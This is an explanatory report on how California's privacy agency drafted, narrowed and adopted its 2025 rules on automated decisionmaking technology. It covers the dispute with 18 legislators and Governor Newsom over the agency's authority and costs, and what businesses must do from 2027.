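# California's automated decisionmaking rules: the privacy agency, the Assembly privacy committee and the 2025 dispute

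## The agency, the committee and the voters' instruction to write rules

California's automated decisionmaking rules are state regulations for businesses that use software to make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or whose loan application to refuse. The California Privacy Protection Agency (the agency, which now also calls itself CalPrivacy) published a draft for formal comment in November 2024. In 2025, 18 state legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom told the agency that the draft went too far, and the agency narrowed it. The law blog Privacy World called the final rules "far less burdensome than originally proposed" in *California Privacy Agency Rolls Out New Regulations and Approves $1.35 Million Penalty* (2025). Businesses must comply with the duties on automated decisions from 1 January 2027.

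Part of the dispute was over how much authority the state's voters had given the agency in 2020 and what role that left for the Legislature.

### Proposition 24

The rules rest on the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 (CCPA), which lets Californians find out what a business has collected about them, make the business delete it, and stop its sale. The Legislature passed the act after more than 629,000 voters signed petitions to put a privacy measure on the ballot. In November 2020 voters amended it by approving Proposition 24, *The California Privacy Rights Act of 2020*, with 56.23 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Law and Agency Initiative (2020)*. The measure gave consumers new rights, such as the right to correct information, and created the agency to write and enforce rules under the CCPA. Its drafters did not trust the Legislature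 to leave the act alone, and noted in the measure's findings that legislators had considered many amending bills in 2019, "some of which would have significantly weakened" the law.

Proposition 24 also added to section 1798.185 of the Civil Code, which lists the subjects on which the regulator must write rules. One new item, originally paragraph (16) of subdivision (a) and now paragraph (15), calls for regulations "governing access and opt-out rights" over businesses' use of "automated decisionmaking technology, including profiling". The regulations must require businesses to respond to access requests with "meaningful information about the logic involved" and a description of the likely outcome for the consumer. Under these rules, a person should be able to ask how a business's software assessed them, and to tell the business not to use it on them.

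The voters did not define automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), though the CCPA does define profiling, as the lawyers Thomas and Desai pointed out in *California Releases Automated Decision Rules in Draft*. Profiling means automated processing of personal information to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their work performance, health, finances or movements. The paragraph instructing the agency to write rules does not mention artificial intelligence either. A 2024 amendment, AB 1008, changed the CCPA's definition of personal information to make clear that an AI system capable of outputting such information can contain it, but left the instruction on automated decisions unchanged. The agency therefore had to decide how much software must contribute to a decision before the decision counts as automated, and this became the main point of dispute.

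A neighboring paragraph in the same list covers risk assessments. Businesses whose handling of personal information poses a significant risk to privacy or security must regularly submit an assessment to the agency that weighs the benefits of the processing against the risks to consumers. The stated goal is "restricting or prohibiting the processing" where the risks to privacy outweigh the benefits.

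The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2025), read these instructions as a "narrow grant of authority" to clarify how existing access and opt-out rights apply to ADMT. It complained that the agency had instead written more than 45 pages of ADMT rules extending to bias, explainability and model training. But the privacy group EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America argued in EPIC's *Comments to the CPPA on Proposed Regulations* that the same provision gave the agency "clear authority" to regulate the technology.

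The text partly supports each side. The list in section 1798.185 opens with a general instruction to adopt regulations that further the purposes of the CCPA, "including, but not limited to" the listed subjects, which favors the broad reading. CalChamber's word "existing" also fits the act poorly, since the opt-out rights elsewhere in it concern the sale and sharing of information, not automated decisions. But the ADMT paragraph covers only access and opt-out, and a duty to test software for bias is not closely related to either. The measure's statement of purpose does not settle the dispute, because the voters asked for stronger consumer privacy "while giving attention to the impact on business and innovation".

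### The board and the steps of rulemaking

A five-member board governs the agency. The Governor appoints the chair and one other member, and the Attorney General, the Senate Rules Committee and the Speaker of the Assembly appoint one each. Under Proposition 24 the members must stay free of external influence and may neither seek nor take instructions from anyone. They serve for at most eight consecutive years, at the pleasure of whoever appointed them, so a Governor who dislikes the board's direction can replace two of the five.

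California's Administrative Procedure Act sets out how an agency makes a regulation:

1. The agency publishes a notice, the proposed text and an initial statement of reasons, as the digest of LegiPlex's *AB 1232* (2025) explains.
2. The public comments in writing, and at a hearing if the agency holds one.
3. If the agency changes the text substantially, it publishes the revision and takes comments on the changes.
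4. The board votes on the final text. It may not delegate this vote to the chair or the executive director.
5. The Office of Administrative Law (OAL), a separate state office, reviews the regulation and approves or rejects it.

The six standards OAL applies are necessity, authority, clarity, consistency, reference and nonduplication, according to the digest of LegiScan's *CA AB887* (2013). Authority, the requirement that a statute empower the agency to regulate, mattered most here. An agency can appeal a rejection to the Governor, according to the digest of the California Legislature's *SB 353* (2011). A Governor who overrules OAL must send the reasons to the rules committees of both houses, under the Government Code provision published by FindLaw.

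The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Board Handbook* (2024) allows members to consult interested people before a rulemaking starts. Once the notice is out, members should not discuss the rulemaking with interested third parties except at a public board meeting. The handbook's separate guidance on contacts with government officials makes an exception for a member's appointing authority.

### What the Assembly committee can and cannot do

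The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had 15 members in 2025, with Rebecca Bauer-Kahan as chair. It works mostly on bills. Its *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* (2025) lists 90 bills referred that year, 83 of them heard over nine hearings, and 35 that Newsom signed. Of the bills referred, 31 concerned privacy and 20 concerned artificial intelligence. The committee also oversees the state's Department of Technology. The summary's description of the committee's jurisdiction does not name the privacy agency.

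The committee has no formal part in approving the agency's rules. Legislators do not vote at any of the five steps above, and the committee does not appoint anyone to the board. It can question officials at a hearing, and its members can write to the agency like anyone else. An Assembly member may also ask the Speaker to have a policy committee study a proposed or existing regulation, as Fox and Hounds Daily's *An Additional Role for Legislators in Agency Rulemaking* (2016) describes, but such a study cannot veto the regulation.

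Legislative committees have a stronger tool, but only after a rule exists. Section 11349.7 of the Government Code, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires OAL to start a "priority review" when a legislative committee believes that a regulation fails the legal standards. The section is in an article on existing regulations. Under the Legislature's joint rules, a rules committee must first approve the request, according to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*. OAL then conducts the review.

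California Globe notes that legislators can also press an agency through its budget. That pressure is weaker than usual on this agency because Proposition 24 appropriates $10 million a year for its operations, adjusted for the cost of living. The Legislature decides any funding above that amount.

Proposition 24 lets the Legislature amend the act by a simple majority of each house, with the Governor's signature, but only if the amendment is "consistent with and further[s]" the measure's purpose and intent. Conflicting legislation that fails this test gives way to the measure. Amendments that strengthen privacy meet the test easily enough. Newsom signed three bills amending the CCPA in September 2024, including AB 1008 and a bill that added neural data to the categories of sensitive information. A bill to delete the ADMT paragraph, or to remove consumers' right to opt out, would be much harder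 to defend. Legislators can still write separate laws on automated decisions, as Bauer-Kahan tried to do with AB 2930 and AB 1018.

### From the preliminary texts to the formal draft

Proposition 24 set a deadline of 1 July 2022 for final regulations. The agency missed it by three years for the rules on automated decisions. It took over rulemaking from the Attorney General only in 2022, and its first package of regulations, which carried out other parts of the measure, took effect in March 2023. *The California Privacy Protection Agency Advances Regulations to Reign in AI* (Hutnik, Burstein and Schneider, 2024) dates the public work on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) to February 2023, when the agency invited preliminary comments.

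The first ADMT draft came out on 27 November 2023, after drafts on risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *California Shares Draft Rules on Audits, Assessments and Automated Decisionmaking* gives their combined length as 77 pages. The drafts were for board discussion and had no legal standing. As quoted in Inside Privacy's *CPPA Releases Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, the first version defined ADMT to include any system that used computation "as whole or part of a system" to make a decision or to "facilitate human decisionmaking". This definition was very wide, since almost any program that a manager consults could be said to facilitate a decision.

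By the following summer, the agency had narrowed its definition slightly. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), dated July, required software to "substantially facilitate" a human decision to meet the definition. This change came well before the letters of 2025, though the list of covered uses stayed long. Mondaq's *Fasten Your Seatbelts* reports that the board voted 4–1 on 8 November 2024 to begin formal rulemaking. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024) came out on 22 November and set both the public hearing and the close of written comments for 14 January 2025. Comments continued after that date, and the file compiled by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) includes a letter of 19 February.

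### What the November 2024 draft required

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) (the November 2024 draft) defined automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) as software that handled personal information and was used to carry out a decision, replace human judgment, or "substantially facilitate" a person's decision. "Substantially facilitate" meant that the person used the software's output as "a key factor". Software that scored people would qualify if a reviewer treated the score as a primary reason for refusing someone.

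The agency illustrated the boundary with spreadsheets. A business is using ADMT if it runs a regression on its best managers' personal information, looks for the same traits among junior staff, and promotes whoever has them. A manager who uses a spreadsheet only to add up the scores that colleagues gave each employee is not using ADMT, because people still make the judgments.

The draft covered three groups of uses. The first was significant decisions, meaning those about access to lending, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment, healthcare or essential goods such as groceries and fuel. Employment included pay and the assignment of work, so the draft would have covered a rideshare company that used software to allocate rides and set drivers' bonuses. The second was "extensive profiling", which included systematic observation of workers, students and applicants; observation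 of people in publicly accessible places; and profiling for behavioral advertising. The third was the use of personal information to train ADMT that could make significant decisions, identify people, profile them by physical or biological traits, or generate deepfakes.

| Use | Notice before use | Opt-out | Access | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant decisions | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |
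| Profiling of workers, students and applicants | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Profiling in public places | Yes | Yes, with exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Profiling for behavioral advertising | Yes | Yes, always | Yes | Yes |
| Training ADMT for the listed uses | Yes | Yes, always | No | Yes |

The business had to give people the notice before processing their information. The notice had to state a specific purpose ("to improve our services" did not qualify) and, except for training, explain the software's logic, its intended output and the role any human would play. If someone opted out at that point, the business could not use the software to process their information. If they opted out later, the business had 15 business days to stop, and could not keep or use the information the software had already processed.

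The opt-out had substantial exceptions. A business could refuse an opt-out if it needed the technology solely for security, fraud prevention or safety. For a significant decision, it could instead let the person appeal to a qualified human who could overturn the result. Employers and schools were also exempt for some uses, including hiring and admissions, if they had checked that the software worked as intended and did not discriminate. This condition was one way the draft moved from privacy toward the wider regulation of AI that CalChamber objected to.

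Under the access right, a business that had used the software had to explain, on request, what output it had produced about the person, how the business had used that output, and how the logic and key parameters had applied to them. An employee who lost a job, or a customer who was refused a loan, through a decision made with ADMT would also have received notice of this right within 15 business days.

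Behavioral advertising was a particularly broad category. Proposition 24 had dealt with "cross-context" advertising, which draws on a person's activity across different businesses. The agency's definition also covered activity within a business's own websites and services, so a retailer that built profiles of its own customers to choose their advertisements would have had to let them opt out. Advertising based only on the current visit was excluded, as long as the business did not build a profile from that visit or pass the information to a third party.

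The risk assessment requirement applied more widely. A business had to complete an assessment before selling or sharing personal information, before most processing of sensitive information, and before any of the uses in the table. It also needed one before using personal information to train AI capable of operating as a generative model, such as a large language model, even where the ADMT duties did not apply. The business had to weigh the benefits against the harms to privacy, file a shortened version of the assessment with the agency, and provide the full version within 10 business days if the agency or the Attorney General requested it. If the risks to consumers' privacy outweighed the benefits, the business could not go ahead with the processing.

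## The letters from 18 legislators and Governor Newsom, and the replies

After the Los Angeles wildfires, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) extended the comment period on the November 2024 draft to 19 February 2025, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. On the last day, 14 members of the Assembly and four senators sent the agency's board a two-page letter on the Legislature's letterhead, *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025).

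### What the legislators argued

The legislators' main objection was that the agency "does not have authority to regulate any AI (generative or otherwise)". They wrote that Proposition 24 does not mention AI and that the Legislature had not since given the agency power over it. They cited the Government Code's definition of authority, the standard that OAL would later apply to the final rules. They did not deny that the agency could write some rules on ADMT, but they wanted these "scaled back" to the specific issue in section 1798.185.

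They also argued that AI policy belonged with elected officials. The Legislature had considered many AI bills in 2024, and Newsom had signed almost 20 and vetoed a few. The legislators rejected what they called board member Liebert's "unfortunate suggestion" that the Legislature could not legislate adequately on AI. They wrote that the board must work with the Legislature and the Governor "rather than act alone", but cited no law that requires this. Proposition 24 forbids board members to take instructions from anyone, though it does not bar them from considering other people's views.

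Finally, the legislators complained that the board had voted to proceed knowing that the rules would cost $3.5 billion in the first year and $1.0 billion a year for the next ten, and would initially eliminate 98,000 jobs. They urged the agency to "redraft all of your regulations" to minimize the cost, and warned that the rules could worsen a possible $2 billion state deficit in 2025.

### Who signed the letter, and who wrote it

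Five of the 15 members of the Assembly privacy committee signed the legislators' letter: Jacqui Irwin, the lead signer; Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair; Joe Patterson; Gail Pellerin; and Cottie Petrie-Norris. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, did not sign. The signers wrote "as Members of the California Legislature" and did not claim to speak for the committee.

The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee does not seem to have taken a position of its own on the agency's draft. The introduction to the committee's summary of its year covers bills and hearings, but not the draft. The Daily Journal's *Tech industry clashes with California Privacy Agency over AI, data rules* (2025) described the agency's February hearing and Bauer-Kahan's latest AI bill, but reported no comment from her on the draft.

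Irwin later confirmed to Bloomberg Government that CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, had drafted the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025). CalChamber declined to say whether it was involved. A coalition of business groups representing companies such as Meta had also urged lawmakers to press the agency.

The letter does not mention CalChamber, but its arguments closely match those in *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), the comment that CalChamber filed under its own name a day earlier. In that comment, CalChamber likewise noted that Proposition 24 does not refer to AI, listed the AI bills that Newsom had signed or vetoed, and asked the agency to defer to elected representatives. CalChamber also asked supporters to write to the board, the Legislature and the Governor's Office on its campaign page, *California Privacy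 Protection Agency's Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation*.

The letter is poor evidence that 18 legislators had studied the draft rules and independently reached the same view of them. Interest groups often write letters for legislators, though this doesn't make the arguments in them any weaker.

### Where the cost figures came from

The legislators' three main figures come from *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), an economic analysis prepared for the agency. The figures cover the whole package of regulations, not just the ADMT rules.

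| Part of the package | Cost in the first year | Cost in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.0 billion | $308–615 million |
| ADMT | $835 million | $125–250 million |
| Updates to existing rules | $369 million | None estimated |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | $31–62 million |

The ADMT rules accounted for about a quarter of the first-year cost, and cybersecurity audits for more than half. The statute expressly calls for annual cybersecurity audits, so the legislators' strongest objection about the agency's authority did not apply to the most expensive part of the package.

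The ADMT estimate was rough. Behnke and colleagues assumed that each business would need a software developer for four to six hours a day over 60 working days, at $91.14 an hour, for a total of $21,874 to $32,810. They did not know how many of the 52,326 businesses subject to the CCPA would have to follow the ADMT rules, so they averaged the results for 25, 50 and 100 percent of them.

The legislators presented the $1.0 billion a year as an ongoing cost after the first year. In the analysis, it is an average over the first ten years and appears to include the expensive first year. The later costs in the table add up to between $464 million and $927 million a year.

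The 98,000 jobs the legislators cited represent slower growth in employment rather than a fall. Behnke and colleagues forecast the state's economy with and without the rules, and found that the rules would lead to about 98,000 fewer new jobs in 2027, a difference of less than half of one percent. Most of the effect came from a projected $31 billion fall in investment, much larger than the compliance costs. The California Department of Finance (2024), which reviewed the analysis, noted that the shortfall would reach as many as 126,000 jobs in 2030 before becoming a gain of 241,000 in 2036. The legislators mentioned neither the larger shortfall nor the later gain.

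That gain deserves some skepticism. In the analysis, it depends on the audits and risk assessments reducing businesses' and consumers' losses from cybercrime by an average of $18.6 billion a year. Behnke and colleagues could not quantify the benefits of the ADMT rules, such as less discrimination in hiring. The Department of Finance asked the agency to explain why investment across the state would rise by $257 billion, or nearly 36 percent, by 2036.

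Others thought the analysis understated the costs. CMC (2024), a critique that CalChamber published, objected that the $3.5 billion figure covered only wages and payments to contractors and left out how consumers and businesses might respond to the rules.

The warning about the 2025 deficit was unfounded, because the analysis assumed the rules would take effect in 2027. A warning about later budgets would have had a stronger basis, since the Department of Finance cited a projected loss of $2.7 billion in state tax revenue in the rules' first year.

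### Newsom's letter and the agency's answer

Newsom wrote to the board on 23 April 2025, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side* quotes his warning that the rules "could create significant unintended consequences and impose substantial costs". He wrote that the Governor's Office had been telling the agency's staff this for a year.

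According to *Echoing Big Tech, Newsom warns privacy watchdog on AI* (Katzenberger, Politico, 2025), Newsom said he agreed with the 18 legislators. He was also "pleased" that the board had asked its staff earlier in April to remove generative AI from the proposed opt-out and risk assessment requirements. The board had therefore started to narrow the draft before he wrote.

Newsom's position on the agency's authority was milder than the legislators'. He accepted that Proposition 24 required the agency to issue regulations, and wrote that it could do so "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". Neither KQED nor Katzenberger reported which areas he meant, apart from generative AI.

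Newsom wrote that the costs would "threaten California's enduring dominance in technological innovation". This went further than the agency's own analysis, in which Behnke and colleagues expected the industries most affected, mainly information and finance, to keep more than 99 percent of their revenue. They did expect some business to move to other states, but they lacked the company-level data to predict how individual firms would fare against competitors elsewhere. Their analysis therefore cannot rule out that some leading AI companies would suffer.

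Tom Kemp, the agency's executive director, replied that the board and staff "continue to refine the draft regulations" and would discuss them again on 1 May. He thanked the Governor's Office for its engagement but did not respond to the claim about the mandate. The agency was firmer with Congress, writing to a House committee on 12 May to oppose a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state laws on AI and automated decisions. In announcing the letter, the agency stressed that California's voters had directed it to write these regulations (CPPA, 2025).

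A firmer answer to Newsom would have been difficult because the board was divided. Jennifer Urban, the chair, supported giving consumers broad control over how automated tools used their data, Katzenberger reported. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had helped draft Proposition 24, thought strict rules could expose the agency to legal threats. At the April meeting, he worried that industry lawsuits would overwhelm the agency's small staff with paperwork, according to KQED.

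### The coalition's reply

Supporters of the draft answered the legislators on 15 April, a week before Newsom wrote, in a letter to the agency published by EPIC (2025). The 28 organizations and three individuals who signed it included the state's labor federation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the nurses' and screen actors' unions, and an ACLU group. They asked the board to continue the rulemaking that voters had ordered, and called the pressure on it an "anti-democratic assault on a state agency". They also complained about the January removal of Vinhcent Le, a board member who had championed protections for consumers and workers.

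The coalition read the legislators' call to "redraft all" of the regulations as a demand to start over, and said the call showed a "fundamental misunderstanding of the agency's legal authority". This was not quite fair, because the legislators had asked for a redraft to reduce costs and had accepted that the agency could write narrower ADMT rules. The coalition did not dispute the cost figures.

Its argument was stronger when it questioned the motives behind the appeal to the Legislature. Many of the business groups that wanted the agency to defer to legislators, it wrote, were also opposing regulation of automated decisions in the Legislature. On the day of the coalition's letter, CalChamber's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025) told the Assembly privacy committee that CalChamber opposed the chair's own bill on the subject, partly because the bill covered lower-risk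 uses. A group can believe that elected officials should decide and still oppose a particular bill, but a group that wanted no new rules from anyone would have taken the same two positions.

Jake Snow, an attorney at the ACLU of Northern California, told KQED that the agency had "really broad authority" to make rules. He said AI rules were part of privacy law because they govern people's control over how others use information about them.

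### Testing the claim about authority

The legislators' claim that the agency could not regulate "any AI" is too broad, because section 1798.185 includes a paragraph on automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) that covers access and opt-out rights. A lender that lets a machine-learning model refuse loans is using ADMT whether or not anyone calls the model AI, and the voters did not exempt such a model by leaving out the term "AI."

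CalChamber made a more careful version of the argument in its February comment. It said that a decision is not "automated" if a person can overturn it, and that software that merely supports a decision does not make one. On this reading, the agency could regulate only decisions made without human involvement. The November 2024 draft went well beyond that, since it covered software whose output was a key factor in a person's decision.

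The CPPA responded to this reasoning in *FSOR Appendix B*, part of its Final Statement of Reasons. The appendix answers comments on the narrowed draft of May 2025, not the February letter, but several commenters had repeated the February arguments. The agency pointed out that the voters had not limited its authority to "solely" automated decisions and had also included profiling. A business can profile someone without deciding anything about them, so the word "profiling" supports a wider reading than CalChamber's.

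CalChamber also argued that Proposition 24 had not created a separate right to opt out of ADMT. In its view, the agency could only explain how the existing opt-outs, such as the one from the sale of information, applied when a business used the technology. But those opt-outs already apply whatever technology a business uses, so on that reading the voters' instruction would have had little effect. CalChamber also departed from the strictest form of its argument by proposing to let people opt out when ADMT made a significant decision about them without human involvement, so in practice the disagreement was about how far the opt-out should reach.

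Some parts of the draft went beyond the statute's wording but were still closely tied to it. CalChamber objected that the statute's ADMT paragraph does not mention notices before use, but people cannot opt out of something they do not know about. It made the same objection to rules on explainability, although the paragraph requires businesses to explain the software's logic.

The provisions on training were harder to justify. Training a model on someone's information does not by itself evaluate that person or decide anything about them, yet the draft let people opt out of training with no exceptions. CalChamber also objected to the requirement to test some systems for discrimination, noting that another state body, the Civil Rights Department, was already working on rules about discrimination by automated systems in employment.

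The draft's risk assessments rested on a different paragraph of the statute. CalChamber quoted Mactaggart as telling the board in November 2024 that automated decisionmaking "was specifically omitted" from that paragraph during drafting. His recollection is useful evidence of what the drafters intended, but the paragraph voters approved applies based on how risky the processing is and does not exclude automated decisions.

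CalChamber also argued that the agency was adopting policies that the Legislature had abandoned or Newsom had vetoed, such as impact assessments for automated decisions. This was a reasonable political objection to five unelected board members making the choice, but a weaker legal one, because a bill that failed in 2024 could not take away a power that voters had granted in 2020.

The agency never conceded that it had exceeded its authority. When one commenter wrote in 2025 that the ADMT rules still covered matters under consideration in the Legislature, the agency cited the ADMT paragraph and its general power to adopt rules that further the CCPA's purposes. It added that it looked forward to working with the Legislature and Newsom on future policy. By then it had deleted the references to AI from the draft. It wrote that it was "exercising its discretion" to simplify implementation "at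 this time". The rules could still apply to personal information that a business processed with AI.

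## How the draft was narrowed and adopted

The agency narrowed its draft in the spring of 2025 and then made no further substantive changes. National Law Review's *CPPA Proposes Key Updates to Cybersecurity, Risk Assessment and ADMT CCPA Regulations* describes a modified version that the agency had released by mid-April in response to public feedback. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025), the board discussed the draft at its April meeting, after hundreds of public comments, and considered it again on 1 May.

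On 1 May the board voted 5–0 to seek comments on a revised text. It told staff to "further modify the text in line with today's discussion" first, Privacy Daily's *Calif. Privacy Agency Provides 'More Time to Digest' Revised ADMT Draft* (2025) reports. The agency published the May 2025 draft on 9 May and took comments until 2 June, longer than the 15 days the law requires. It could not keep revising for long, because it had one year to finish the rulemaking or start again, as Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) points out.

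In the second round of comments, the Entertainment Software Association, a trade group, welcomed "significant improvements" but wanted more changes to the rules on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. Another commenter called the key definitions overly broad, but the CPPA disagreed. On 24 July the board again voted 5–0, adopting the rules without further substantive changes, according to Faegre Drinker (2025).

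OAL approved the rules on 22 September, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations*. OAL checks whether an agency has the authority to adopt its rules, so the approval gives the CPPA some support in the dispute over its powers. But OAL reviewed only the narrowed text, so the approval doesn't show whether the November draft would have passed.

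### What changed

The table compares the November draft, the CPPA's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* (2024), with the adopted text in the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026).

| Subject | November 2024 draft | Adopted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of ADMT | Includes technology used to "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking" | Includes technology used to "substantially replace human decisionmaking" |
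| Fields of significant decision | Finance, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment, healthcare, essential goods and services | Finance, housing, education, employment, healthcare |
| Behavioral advertising | Notice, opt-out, access and risk assessment | No ADMT duties |
| Other profiling | The same duties for profiling workers, students, applicants and people in public places | Risk assessment only, for some profiling |
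| Training of systems | Notice, opt-out and risk assessment | Risk assessment only, for a shorter list of systems |
| Artificial intelligence | A definition, and risk assessments for training some AI | No mention |

The most important change was to the definition of automated decisionmaking technology. The draft covered software whose output was "a key factor" in a person's decision, but the adopted rules cover it only if the business uses the output "to make a decision without human involvement". For example, a credit score that a loan officer weighs heavily would have triggered the draft's duties, but it does not trigger the adopted ones if the officer genuinely makes the decision.

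A smaller edit affects gig workers. Assigning work now counts as a significant decision only for employees, though decisions about pay still count for independent contractors. A rideshare company whose drivers are contractors therefore has no ADMT duties when it lets software allocate rides, but it does when it lets software set their bonuses.

The adopted rules still cover some advertising. They state that a significant decision "does not include advertising to a consumer", but a business must still complete a risk assessment before it sells or shares personal information. The agency gives the example of a budgeting app that plans to show its users payday-loan advertisements on other websites, based on their finances. A retailer that profiles its own customers to choose advertisements for its own site no longer needs an assessment for that reason alone.

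The adopted rules also still require a risk assessment if a business intends to use personal information to train ADMT for significant decisions, or to train facial recognition, emotion recognition and similar systems. This intent test replaces the draft's test of what a system was capable of doing, though the rules define intent widely enough to include letting others use the information for such training. The agency removed generative models and deepfakes from the list of training uses that require an assessment.

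The risk assessment requirements became less demanding. The agency dropped the draft's ban on processing whose risks outweigh its benefits, and the adopted rules only restate the statute's goal. Businesses report how many assessments they completed and for which activities, rather than filing a summary of each one. They have 30 calendar days to provide a full report on request, up from 10 business days. According to Privacy World, the revisions addressed possible constitutional problems with the assessment requirements.

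The adopted rules are stricter than the draft in one respect, because the agency removed the opt-out exception for security, fraud prevention and safety. A bank that uses software alone to refuse accounts to suspected fraudsters must now offer an opt-out or an appeal, though it can withhold details that would help people evade its checks.

### The test of human involvement

The adopted rules do not accept just any person's participation as human involvement. The reviewer must:

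1. know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision;
2. review and analyze the output, along with any other information relevant to the decision; and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If the reviewer fails any part, the software is still ADMT. The notice requirements confirm this, because a business must explain a person's role in the process even when that role does not amount to "human involvement".

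The test sets no minimum time for a review, does not require the reviewer to record reasons, and does not specify how much information beyond the score the reviewer must seek. A recruiter who spends two minutes on each file might therefore pass or fail the test, depending on what the job requires and what is in the file.

### What businesses must do from 1 January 2027

The ADMT duties apply to any business subject to the CCPA that uses ADMT to make a significant decision about someone. A business that already does so has until 1 January 2027 to comply.

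The business must give notice when or before it collects the information it plans to process with ADMT. If it collected the information earlier for another purpose, it must give notice before using ADMT on it. The notice must state the specific decision, so "to make a significant decision" is too vague. It must also explain what kinds of personal information affect the output, how the business uses that output, and how it will decide about people who opt out. The business may include all of this in the privacy notice it already gives at collection.

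People can then opt out. The business must offer at least two ways to do so, and a cookie banner does not count. The business may not make people create an account or verify their identity to opt out. If someone opts out after processing has begun, the business has 15 business days to stop and must pass the instruction on to its service providers. The agency dropped the draft's ban on keeping or using information the software had already processed.

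The business can offer an appeal to a human reviewer instead of an opt-out. The reviewer must understand the output, consider what the person submits and have authority to change the decision. These requirements resemble the human involvement test, but they apply only when someone appeals. A business that expects few appeals will probably find this cheaper than having a qualified person review every case.

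After a decision, people can ask for an explanation. The business must tell them why it used the technology, how the technology processed their information to produce its output, and how the business used that output in the decision. It can withhold trade secrets. The draft required businesses to give people a separate notice of this right after some adverse decisions. The agency removed that requirement, so a person who missed the first notice may never learn that they can ask.

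A business need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the technology solely for hiring or admissions, or solely for assigning work and setting pay, provided the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The business must still give notice and an explanation. These exceptions do not cover promotions, demotions or dismissals, so an employer that lets software decide whom to dismiss must offer an opt-out or an appeal.

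### An example with 1,000 job applicants

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for a job. Its software scores all of them, rejects 800 without anyone seeing them, and passes the other 200 to a recruiter. The recruiter understands the scores, reads each file and can overrule the software.

Under the November 2024 draft, if the score was a key factor in the recruiter's decisions, the company would have had to notify all 1,000 applicants before the screening and explain the software's role to anyone who asked.

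Under the adopted rules, the 800 rejections are automated decisions because the software made them alone, but the other 200 decisions are not, because the recruiter meets all three parts of the test. In practice, the company must notify all 1,000 applicants because it cannot know in advance whom the software will reject. Afterwards, the 800 can demand an explanation, while the 200 have a much weaker claim to one because a person decided their cases.

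Unless the hiring exception applies, the company must let the 800 applicants opt out of the screening or let those it rejects appeal to a person. Even under the exception, it must name the exception in its notice and explain the decision to rejected applicants who ask. To qualify, the software must assess only applicants' ability to do the job. Software that also predicted whether they would join a union would probably not qualify, because the rules exclude interest in unionizing from "performance at work".

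The draft would have required a company using the exception to evaluate the software for accuracy and discrimination, or review the vendor's evaluation, and to put safeguards in place. The adopted version requires only that the software work and not unlawfully discriminate. A company can therefore rely on the exception without ever testing its software, if the software happens to be sound, and can lose the exception despite careful testing if the software turns out to discriminate. Rejected applicants will struggle to find out whether the software meets the standard, because the required notice need not include any test results.

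Suppose the recruiter also reviews the 800 rejections. If the recruiter properly analyzes each one, the whole process falls outside the ADMT rules, and the company does not have to tell applicants that it scored them. Under the November draft, the duties would still have applied as long as the score was a key factor. If the recruiter only clicks to confirm each rejection, the adopted rules still apply to the 800.

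### The revised estimates

The agency's staff estimated that the changes would cut first-year compliance costs from $834 million to $143 million, according to *California regulator weakens AI rules*, a CalMatters story republished by LAist. They also predicted that 90 percent of the businesses initially required to comply would no longer have to. The $834 million figure is almost identical to the original $835 million estimate for the ADMT rules, so these reductions probably apply only to those rules, not the whole package.

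The agency estimated that the ten-year cost of the whole package would fall from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). Changes to the ADMT rules cannot account for all of this reduction. Those rules would have cost at most about $3.1 billion over ten years on the original figures, so even deleting them would have left about $1.8 billion of the reduction unexplained. The agency had also eased other parts of the package, for instance by phasing in the cybersecurity audits.

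The estimate of how many businesses the ADMT rules no longer cover is uncertain. The number covered in the original analysis was only an assumption, and the number still covered will depend on how many companies decide that their reviewers meet the human involvement test.

### Complaints from advocates and business

Supporters of stronger rules told CalMatters that employers could now escape the rules by claiming that software only advises a person. This overstates what the text allows, because the person must analyze the software's output and be able to change the decision. An employer that only makes the claim, or whose reviewer approves whatever the software recommends, would not meet that requirement.

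The complaint is stronger as a prediction about enforcement. A business judges for itself whether its reviewers pass, and it sends no notice if it decides they do. The people affected may then never learn that software scored them, so they would have little reason to complain. The CPPA can investigate and audit businesses, but it would have to find out how reviewers work in practice, for example by checking how often they depart from the software's recommendations.

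Advocates also lost coverage of many cases in which a conscientious reviewer gives a score too much weight. The November draft would have covered these cases. The adopted rules do not, so enforcement cannot restore that coverage, even if every business complies fully.

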